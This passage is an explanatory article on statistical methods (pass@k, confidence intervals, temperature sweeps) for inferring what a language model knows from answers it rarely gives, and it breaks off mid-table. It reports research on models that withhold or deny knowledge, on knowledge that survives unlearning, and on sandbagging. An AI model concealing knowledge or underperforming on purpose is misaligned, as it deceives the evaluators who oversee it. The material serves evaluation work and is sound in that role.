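# Inferring What a Language Model Knows from Answers It Rarely Gives

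## What a rare correct answer could mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, with each piece chosen partly at random. If it is asked the same question a thousand times, it may give many different answers. For everyday facts, the answers differ mostly in wording. For obscure facts, and for facts that developers have trained a model not to state, the correct answer may appear only once or a handful of times among hundreds of wrong ones. Testers then have to decide whether the model knows the fact. They care because some of these facts are private or dangerous, and because a model might deliberately do badly on a test.

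### One question, many answers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and, through a long series of computations on these lists, calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The system then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

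Randomness enters when a token is picked. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with the length of each piece equal to the token's probability. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart still often lands on another. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same answer every time. The model supplies the probabilities, and choosing from them is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ warns against the idea that the model supplies a "best" next word.

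The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

These products shrink fast, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of one in 1,000 has a natural logarithm of about −6.9. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute the log-probability of any answer, even one the model has never produced.

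A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns, under fixed settings, to every answer it could give to one prompt. Each sample is one draw from this distribution. The success rate, p, is the probability that a sample contains the correct answer in any wording.

Greedy decoding shows only one answer from this distribution, which can be misleading. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models after "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge. Greedy answers often suggested that the knowledge was gone, but repeated sampling recovered it. This is partly because greedy decoding never selects the token that would start the sensitive answer, but once a sample includes that token, the model gives the rest of the answer a high probability.

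Two answers can be equally rare for different reasons. A ten-token answer has a probability of about one in 1,000 if each token has a probability of one half, or if the first token has a probability of about one in 1,000 and the other nine are nearly certain. The second pattern looks much more like a stored fact.

### A code and a nationality

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a ten-digit code and gets the correct one once in 1,000 samples. The evaluator also asks for the nationality of a little-known person and gets the correct country three times in 1,000. The correct code is much stronger evidence that the model knows the answer, even though it came up less often. There are only about two hundred countries, so a model that knows nothing about the person will still name the right one now and then. Guessing should almost never produce the correct code, which is one of ten billion possibilities.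 However, the prompt may have contained a hint, or the grader (the program, person or model that marks the answers) may have made a mistake.

Birthdays lie in between. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that guessed evenly among 365 dates would be right two or three times in 1,000. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess even when told not to because most tests give a point for a correct answer and no more for "I don't know" than for a wrong one, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

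### Four explanations

A rare correct answer may be a lucky guess, or it may come from partial knowledge, knowledge that is hard to recall, or knowledge that the model withholds. Sampling more answers under the same settings gives a more precise success rate and shows what kinds of wrong answers the model gives, but it is of limited help in distinguishing these explanations. The model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of the last, so every sample has the same chance of being correct, whatever the explanation. An evaluator learns more about which explanation is right by changing the conditions.

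If luck is the cause, correct answers should continue to appear at the guessing baseline, the rate expected if the model did not know the fact. Rewording the question should change the answers without favouring the correct one. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They counted an answer as confident only if it was among the model's three most likely answers for at least five paraphrases of the question, and classed the rest as guesswork.

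Partial knowledge is harder to detect, because it passes that test. When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored a fact about the writer, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Such a clue raises the success rate above blind guessing and still works when the question is reworded. An evaluator can expose it by replacing the person with an invented one who has a similar name. Saynova and colleagues collected more than 8,000 confident answers about nonexistent people from each of three models. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly, and found that the model had probably relied on surface cues for 510 of them. In the nationality case, a name that suggested the right country would probably produce the correct answer far more often than three times in 1,000,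 so if the model is relying on the name at all, the name presumably suggests a different country. With the code, partial knowledge might mean knowing the first few digits or a rule for how its issuer composes codes.

A model may also have the whole fact and fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish what a model "encodes" from what it "knows". They say a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it more than half the time when the prompt contains the passage that leads up to it on Wikipedia. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

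GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking", the intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Across all the models tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not directly know. If a model has knowledge that is hard to recall, its success rate should rise when it is given a helpful context, can think first, or is asked the question in reverse. Blind guesses at an arbitrary code should not improve in these conditions, but educated guesses might, since a model can also reason its way to an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore leave thinking out of their test of encoding.

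A rare correct answer can also come from knowledge that a model withholds. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models often refused, deflected or stated falsehoods, but occasionally answered correctly. Truthful answers became more common when the researchers changed the conditions, though no change eliminated the false ones. Luck is a poor explanation, because a truthful answer on such a subject usually contains several specific facts. The frequency of truthful answers is less informative, because the researchers picked the 100 questions with the lowest accuracy out of 960 and preferred questions with mixed answers to ones that the models always refused.

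If a model is withholding what it knows, it should have a low success rate on the suppressed topic but a normal one on equally obscure facts that nobody wanted to suppress. When it fails, it should also tend to refuse or repeat an official line, whereas a guessing model would give many different answers.

The same output can fit several of these explanations. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a test question about a news story in which a Polish bus route to Hel changed its number from 666 to 669. The question asks for the new number. After each of three unlearning methods, the greedy answer lacked the number, but the most revealing of 64 samples contained it. A comparison model retrained without the article also produced 669 within 64 samples. Perhaps 669 is a natural guess after seeing 666, or perhaps the comparison model learned of the story from other texts. Either way, the comparison model's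 result makes 669 much weaker evidence that the unlearned models remember the article.

### Possible, known, concealed

One correct sample proves only that the output is possible. Giving every string of text a positive probability is "a common property" of language models, according to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), so every code is possible, right or wrong. Truncation, a setting that removes unlikely tokens before sampling, is the exception because it can make some strings impossible.

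To claim that the model knows the answer, an evaluator needs a success rate that guessing, clues and hints cannot explain, or some other sign that the model treats the right answer differently from the wrong ones. To claim that the model is concealing the answer, the evaluator also has to show that training, instructions or some motive keeps the model from giving it, since ordinary trouble with recall would have the same effect. "Hidden knowledge" is a broader term for anything a model knows but seldom or never states, whatever the cause.

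The middle claim depends on what "know" means, and people use the word in different ways. Some sceptics hold that a language model cannot know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. They argue that tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, much as humans came to track some truths although evolution selected them for reproduction.

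Specialists disagree about whether language models know things. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that current models know things and 11% affirmed it. Among the computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% affirmed it. Philosophers do tend to agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, either because a guess is not a belief or because nothing justifies it.

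Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it does if knowledge requires only a belief that supports mostly correct predictions about related matters. An evaluator therefore needs to choose an operational definition, meaning a test with a stated pass mark, before looking at the samples.

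The simplest candidate is that a model knows something if it produces the answer reliably. Calderon and colleagues' rule, which requires more than half of the answers to be correct on every question, is a clear example. By that rule the model knows neither the code nor the nationality, and no rare answer can count as known. The rule suits someone who wants to rely on a model for facts, but it is a bad fit for someone worried about what a model might reveal, because on its own it doesn't distinguish a secret that appears once in 1,000 samples from one the model has never encountered.

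Ranking tests whether the right answer scores above the plausible wrong ones, and it can credit a model with answers that it never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that some right answers ranked first by a score taken from the model's internal states but never appeared in 1,000 samples. A code with a probability of one in 1,000 may well outrank every other code if most of the remaining probability goes to refusals, but a country with a probability of three in 1,000 will nearly always rank below other countries.

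The remaining candidate is the model's use of the fact in other tasks. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On two-option questions where the right choice depended on that gender, it did about as well as a model that had the information in its prompt, while the original model, without this training, performed at or near chance.

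Use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for attributing beliefs to a model, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. They point out that true beliefs help a system perform better whether it aims to inform or to deceive, so this test suits concealment better than the other two tests. It is hard to apply in practice because someone has to devise a task in which the fact makes a difference, and there may be no such task for an arbitrary ten-digit code unless the code opens something.

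### Two errors and an order of work

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. One is false attribution, which means concluding that a model knows something when its correct answers came from luck, hints or grading errors. The other is missed concealment, which means concluding that a model does not know something when it is withholding that knowledge. With the same evidence, a stricter standard for knowledge makes false attribution less likely and missed concealment more likely. Reducing both requires more than one kind of evidence.

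The evaluator first samples repeatedly and estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. The evaluator then varies the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, and reads log-probabilities directly, which can detect answers too rare to sample. Best-of-n, which keeps whichever of n samples a scorer ranks highest, tests whether the right answer can be recognised among the wrong ones. Next, the evaluator needs to control for luck and grading errors before extrapolating to larger sample counts, because a curve fitted to lucky guesses predicts only how often lucky guesses will occur. After that, the evaluator can consider how to interpret the absence of an answer from every sample, and can apply the methods to evaluations of capability and of sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance that makes a capability look weaker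 than it is.

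## Sampling repeatedly and computing pass@k

To measure how often a model answers a question correctly, an evaluator has to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. The calculation is short, but several obvious shortcuts give wrong results when correct answers are rare.

### Counting correct answers

The evaluator fixes the prompt and sampling settings, draws n independent samples, grades them, and counts the number correct, c. The natural estimate of the success rate p is c/n.

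Fixing the prompt means fixing everything the model reads, because adding text can change p a great deal. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics questions that came with the first half of a worked solution. When they tested the models on the training questions with and without this hint, pass@8 was 27.34% lower without it for the smaller model and 10.83% lower for the larger one. A success rate therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it, and an average over several prompts may not match the rate for any of them.

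The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to treat refusals. If a model refuses 900 times in 1,000 and gives the right code once, its success rate is one in 1,000. Dropping the refusals raises the rate to one in 100, but this measures how often the model is right when it answers.

The estimate c/n needs an interval around it. The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events: with three correct answers in 1,000 it runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a negative success rate makes no sense. The "exact" interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 avoids this. Its lower limit is the success rate at which c or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which c or fewer would have that probability. Statistical software finds both limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves over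 the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(c, n − c + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(c + 1, n − c)

For the nationality that came up three times in 1,000 samples, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, which includes the 0.5% a model would score by guessing evenly among two hundred countries. For the ten-digit code that came up once, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, and even the low end is about 250,000 times the rate of blind guessing.

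### From one sample to k samples

If one sample is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The measure comes from research on programs that write code, where a computer can test every attempt. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, noted that this estimate can vary a lot between runs. They drew 200 samples for each problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. Their model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, which asked for a function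 to undo a simple scrambling of text, a single sample had only a 0.5% chance of passing, which by the formula above gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

Given c correct answers among n samples, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With n = 1,000, c = 3 and k = 100, a random group of 100 misses the first correct answer with probability 900/1,000, then the second with probability 899/999 and the third with probability 898/998:

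1 − (900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) ≈ 0.27

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k. Any k of the n samples are k independent samples, so each group of k contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The fraction of groups that contain a correct answer therefore has this same expected value, even though the groups overlap.

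Putting c/n straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example it gives 0.26. To see the bias, suppose p is one half and the evaluator draws two samples to estimate pass@2, which is really 0.75. The shortcut gives 0 if neither sample is correct, 0.75 if one is, and 1 if both are. These outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average is 0.625. The average is too low because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimates of p add less to the result than underestimates take away. Equivalently, the shortcut draws k samples with replacement from the n collected, so it can count the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a model can look better merely because someone sampled it more often.

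An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the success rate in the nationality example is between 0.06% and 0.87%, pass@100 is between 6% and 58%.

### No correct answers, and how many samples to draw

When no sample is correct, the estimator gives zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the estimated standard error is then also zero, although neither figure shows that p is zero. Bootstrap intervals, computed by randomly resampling the observed results, have the same problem. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) explains that they collapse to a single point at zero because resampling failures can only produce more failures.

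The exact method still gives a useful upper limit. An evaluator can ask which success rate would make n straight failures just 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, often called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 failures, p may still be as high as 0.3%. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in the next 1,000 samples. The 0.3% limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at 0.37%.

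An evaluator who used this method repeatedly would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. Testing more questions raises the chance that at least one limit is too low. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n to get a limit that holds for all M questions at once. If a model fails 1,000 times on each of 100 secrets, this limit is about 0.76%.

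The same calculation, run before the test, shows how many samples to draw. The evaluator chooses the smallest success rate worth detecting and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer | Chance that 1,000 samples contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% |
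| 0.01% | 29,956 | 90% |

If the true success rate for the ten-digit code is one in 1,000, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing the code. Measuring a rare success rate takes far more samples than finding a single correct answer, because the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of correct answers. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of 20% of that rate, the evaluator needs about 25 correct answers, which takes about 25,000 samples.

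These calculations require the evaluator to fix n in advance. Sampling until the first correct answer and reporting one success in n tries exaggerates the success rate, because a lucky early hit produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, such reports would average about 0.7%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-success limit to audits of software that detects AI-written text, notes that anyone who chooses when to stop based on the results needs a different, sequential method.

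### Samples that are not independent

All these formulas treat every sample as an independent draw with the same p. Evaluation software can break this assumption without producing an error message.

Caching can cause this, because some evaluation programs and model services store answers and reuse them when the same prompt arrives again. If 1,000 requests produce ten new answers and 990 copies, the evaluator has only ten samples, and if all ten fail, p could still be as high as 26%. A service may also store its intermediate computations on the prompt, which is harmless as long as it still samples the tokens of each answer anew.

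Sending the same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, with every request can also produce the same answer every time. To keep an experiment repeatable, an evaluator can use a different seed for each sample and record them all. Counting distinct outputs helps detect repeated answers that aren't independent samples. Hundreds of one-word answers may well be identical by chance, but hundreds of identical long explanations suggest a cache, a repeated seed or greedy decoding.

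Samples also depend on each other if they share a context. When a model gives many answers in one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the input for each new one, so it may repeat its first answer, or avoid repeats and work through the possibilities. A model that guessed a different one of 200 countries each time would be certain to name the right one within 200 tries, whereas independent guesses would succeed only 63% of the time. Each sample should therefore start a new conversation.

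### What pass@k leaves out

As k grows, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero for every positive p. Pass@k for a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions with a success rate above zero, however small that rate is. For example, in *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model reached a pass@k of 100%, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers.

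Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of questions on which the model's success rate is at least τ. With τ = 0.2, a question counts if the model gets it right at least a fifth of the time. Raising τ shifts the measure from how many questions the model can ever answer to how many it answers dependably.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from 0 to p gives back the pass@k of a single question. Averaging over the questions gives

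pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) form the Beta(1, k) distribution. When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 equals the area under the Cover@τ curve. When k is 100, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7% and 95% on thresholds below 3%, so pass@100 measures almost entirely what a model can do very occasionally.

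Two invented models, each tested on the same 100 questions, show how much the choice of k can matter:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 90% on 40 questions, 0 on the other 60 | 2% on all 100 questions |
| pass@1 | 36% | 2% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 18% |
| pass@100 | 40% | 87% |
| Cover@0.01 | 40% | 100% |
| Cover@0.2 | 40% | 0% |

Model A leads for k below 26, and Model B leads from k = 26 on. Yet Model B could be guessing evenly among fifty options on every question and know nothing. Dragoi and colleagues proved that a model whose Cover@τ is at least as high at every threshold also has a pass@k at least as high at every k, so the lead can change only if the two Cover@τ curves cross.

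Real models show milder versions of this pattern. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had nearly vanished. They suggest that the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

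A developer choosing a product needs to know the improvement at k = 1. A large k is more useful to an evaluator looking for a leaked secret, because even one disclosure may do harm, provided that a guess could not have produced the same answer. Cover@τ with a very low threshold would also suit that evaluator, but it does not reduce the amount of sampling. A 95% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from zero requires about 300 samples per question.

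### Estimating pass@k from few samples

Few evaluators can afford hundreds of samples on each of several hundred questions, and the unbiased estimator works only if every question has at least k samples. Hierarchical models get around this by using the results on all the questions together. They treat each question's success rate as a draw from a shared distribution, usually a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the number of correct answers as the result of n tries at that rate. After fitting α and β to the counts, the evaluator can calculate pass@k for any k:

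pass@k = 1 − β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average success rate is 10% and pass@10 is 45%. If every question had a success rate of exactly 10%, pass@10 would be 65%. The actual figure is lower because the fitted distribution puts many questions close to zero, where ten tries are unlikely to produce a correct answer. Computing pass@k from a benchmark's average score overestimates it by ignoring this variation between questions.

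In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used a fitted beta distribution in this way to predict pass@k at large k. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) allowed mixtures of up to four beta distributions, though one was enough in 95% of cases. They fitted the model to five samples per question and compared its estimates for k = 60 with estimates from 80 samples. They measured the error on two metrics related to pass@k: the probability that all k attempts succeed, and the average of pass@1 through pass@k. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when c/n was plugged into the formulas. On sets of 30 to 53 competition mathematics problems, the improvement was smaller, with the error falling from 12.9 to 4.8 points in one collection and from 14.8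 to 6.6 in another. With only 30 questions, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues still recommend the unbiased estimator whenever there are at least k samples per question.

The choice of distribution matters most for the questions a model never gets right. Under a plain beta distribution, no question has a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried a "zero-inflated" version, which treats a share of questions as impossible for the model. They found it particularly informative when many success rates were near zero.

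A hierarchical model is a poor basis for judging whether a language model knows a single secret. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, a question with no correct answers in five samples gets an estimated success rate of 5%. That 5% comes entirely from the language model's results on other questions, which are unreliable evidence if developers trained it to withhold this one fact.

A benchmark's overall score is also uncertain. In 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argued for estimating this uncertainty with a hierarchical Bayesian model and stated that there was no obvious way to build a conventional interval for pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu have since derived an exact formula for the variance of the unbiased estimator on each question and shown how to combine the questions. Their main warning is that taking more samples per question does not make up for having too few questions. In a simulation with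 20 questions and 20 samples of each, treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure for predicting performance on other questions of the same kind was 7.3 points. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend reporting estimated success rates with intervals instead of pass@k when samples are scarce, because pass@k often ranks models unstably.

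### Pass@k as a ceiling

Researchers often read pass@k as an upper limit on what a model can do. For example, *APEX-Accounting* (2026), by Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, tests nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies, running each model eight times per task. It describes pass@8 as an "indicative ceiling" on the abilities of current AI agents. Runs that failed because of the model counted as failures, while runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a service error, were excluded.

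Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass@1, at 9.5% against 7.7% for Muse Spark 1.1. At pass@8, Muse Spark 1.1 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, with 21.5% (95% interval 15.3–28.1%) against 20.1% (13.9–26.6%), but the intervals overlap so much that the reversal may be chance. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight runs. Five models did so on none, which gives them bootstrap intervals of 0.0% to 0.0%, but the exact method would put the upper limit at about 1.9% if the 160 tasks are a fair sample of such work.

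Eight runs per task limit what an evaluator can infer. When n equals k, the unbiased estimator only records whether any run succeeded, which is the high-variance method that Chen and colleagues set out to improve. A model with a 5% success rate on a task would fail all eight runs two times in three, and eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives general limits on how much additional runs could raise pass@k. By those limits, an evaluator who knows only that pass@8 is 21.5% can conclude only that pass@80 is between 21.5% and 91%.

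The ceiling also depends on test conditions. When Benchek and colleagues raised the spending limit from $1 to $50 per task, the average share of grading criteria that Claude Fable 5 met rose from 11.8% to 55.2%. Further training can change the ceiling too. Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits how well it could do after more training.

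## Varying temperature and other sampling settings

A success rate depends on the sampling settings. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples may become far more common, or impossible, when the temperature changes. Choosing good settings can greatly reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. How the success rate changes with the settings is much less useful for working out why the answer is rare.

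### What temperature does to a rare answer

Temperature, T, acts each time the system picks a token. The system raises the probability of every candidate token to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + …)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make the candidate tokens' probabilities more equal. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at zero the system always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. The tokens' ranking is the same at every temperature.

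Suppose the first token of the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, a wrong token has 0.90, and eight other wrong tokens have 0.01 each. At temperature 2 the exponent is one half, so the system takes square roots. The square roots are 0.141 for the correct token, 0.949 for the leading wrong one and 0.1 for each of the others, for a total of 1.89. Dividing 0.141 by 1.89 gives 7.5%, nearly four times the original 2%. At temperature 0.5 the system squares the probabilities, and the correct token falls to about 0.05%.

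Most answers are longer than one token. If ten more tokens follow, each with a probability of 0.95 and with the other 0.05 spread evenly over 50 alternatives, the picture changes:

| Temperature | First token | Each later token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 99.99% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 66% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 38% | 0.0005% |

At temperature 2, the whole answer has a probability of about 5 in a million, because fifty unlikely alternatives take probability from the correct token at each of the ten later steps. For a 95% chance of seeing the answer, an evaluator would need 249 samples at temperature 1 and more than 600,000 at temperature 2.

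Raising the temperature slightly makes a token more likely if its log-probability is below the probability-weighted average of the candidates at that step. At temperature 1, the first token is far below this average (−3.91 against −0.54), while each of the ten later tokens is a little above it (−0.05 against −0.39). The ten small losses almost exactly cancel the one large gain, so the success rate of the whole answer peaks very close to temperature 1. The peak would come at a higher temperature if fewer tokens followed the unlikely one, so a one-word nationality can be sampled at a higher temperature than a ten-digit code.

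### Settings that make an answer impossible

At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being selected, but truncation can reduce that chance to zero. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Both methods drop the remaining tokens and rescale the probabilities of the ones they keep.

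In the example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the leading wrong token, because that token's probability is already 0.90. The correct answer then has a probability of exactly zero, so we could learn nothing from a million failed samples about whether the model knows it. A top-p of 0.95 would keep the correct token and raise its probability slightly, to 2.1%.

Many systems apply the temperature before they truncate, so the two settings interact. At temperature 0.5 the leading token has a probability of 99.85%, so even a top-p of 0.99 removes the correct one. A low top-p can also undo a high temperature. At temperature 2 the leading token still has a probability of 50%, so a top-p of 0.2 removes every other token, and the result is the same as greedy decoding.

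*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes problems with a success rate of exactly zero as outside the model's reach, however many samples are drawn. This conclusion is safe only without truncation, which can itself reduce the success rate to zero. To avoid this, an evaluator should set top-p to 1, turn off top-k, and check that the service does not impose its own limits.

### Running a sweep

A sweep measures the success rate at several settings. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) swept temperature for four models on questions about programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. They tried 16 to 38 temperatures per question, between 0.075 and 4.2, usually with 1,500 samples at each. Nearly every question produced a curve with a single peak. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose.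 If the greedy answer was wrong, the rate started at zero, climbed to a peak and fell again. The range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak rate narrowed slowly as questions got harder.

A coarse grid of temperatures is a reasonable start because there is only one peak to find. It could include 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 and 1.6, all without truncation, plus the settings ordinary users get. Temperature 1 belongs in every grid because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

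*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) points out that the best temperature for a single question cannot depend on the number of samples, because the temperature with the highest success rate also has the highest pass@k at every k. The evaluator does not know this temperature in advance, but dividing the samples evenly among five temperatures that include it requires at most five times as many samples as using it alone. In the example above, that means at most 1,245 samples instead of 249, which is still far fewer than sampling only at temperature 2 would require. A small pilot run can reduce the number further.

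Choosing temperatures for a set of questions requires a compromise, because success rates peak at different temperatures for different questions. Orly and colleagues analysed two hard questions with equally high peaks. They found that splitting the samples between the two best temperatures beats using one temperature in between only if the peak success rate is more than twice the rate at the in-between temperature. Otherwise the split wastes too many samples, since each question benefits from only half of them. In their data, the best possible split beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but had a much smaller advantage over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. The best single temperature often rises with the number of samples. With many samples, the easy questions are nearly always solved, so the score depends on the hard ones, which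 may benefit more from a higher temperature.

The evaluator also has to check that the model still makes sense. One way is to ask it, at every setting, questions that are as obscure as the secret but that it normally gets right. If it stops answering those correctly at some setting, its failure to give the secret there is only weak evidence that it doesn't know it. Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly checked facts that their unlearned models were supposed to keep, and found little change across their settings.

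Unlearning can cause incoherence too. One of their models, which had undergone unlearning on hazardous biology, leaked nothing in free-form answers, but many of those answers were gibberish. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as an option in multiple-choice questions, this model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

Trying several settings also makes a high number of correct answers by chance more likely. Suppose a model guesses evenly among 200 countries, and an evaluator draws 1,000 samples at each of five temperatures. The expected number of correct answers is five at each temperature, but there is about an even chance that at least one temperature yields eight or more. Reporting only the best setting would exaggerate the success rate. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a setting with one batch of samples and measuring the rate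 with a fresh batch. Alternatively, the evaluator can divide the significance level by the number of settings, so that each of five tests uses 1% instead of 5%.

If a model fails all of a thousand attempts at each of five temperatures, the upper limit on its average success rate is about 0.06%, but its rate at any one of those temperatures could still be 0.3%.

### What the curves can and cannot distinguish

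Each explanation for a rare answer suggests a curve:

| Explanation | Success rate as the temperature rises from zero |
|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Zero while the model repeats a wrong favourite guess, then a rise as its guesses spread out, then a fall into nonsense |
| Partial knowledge | Similar, but with a higher peak because the model has fewer candidates to choose from |
| Trouble with recall | Zero while a stronger association wins, then a rise, then a fall as later tokens go wrong |
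| Withholding | Zero while the model refuses or repeats a false answer, then a rise as alternatives gain ground, then a fall |

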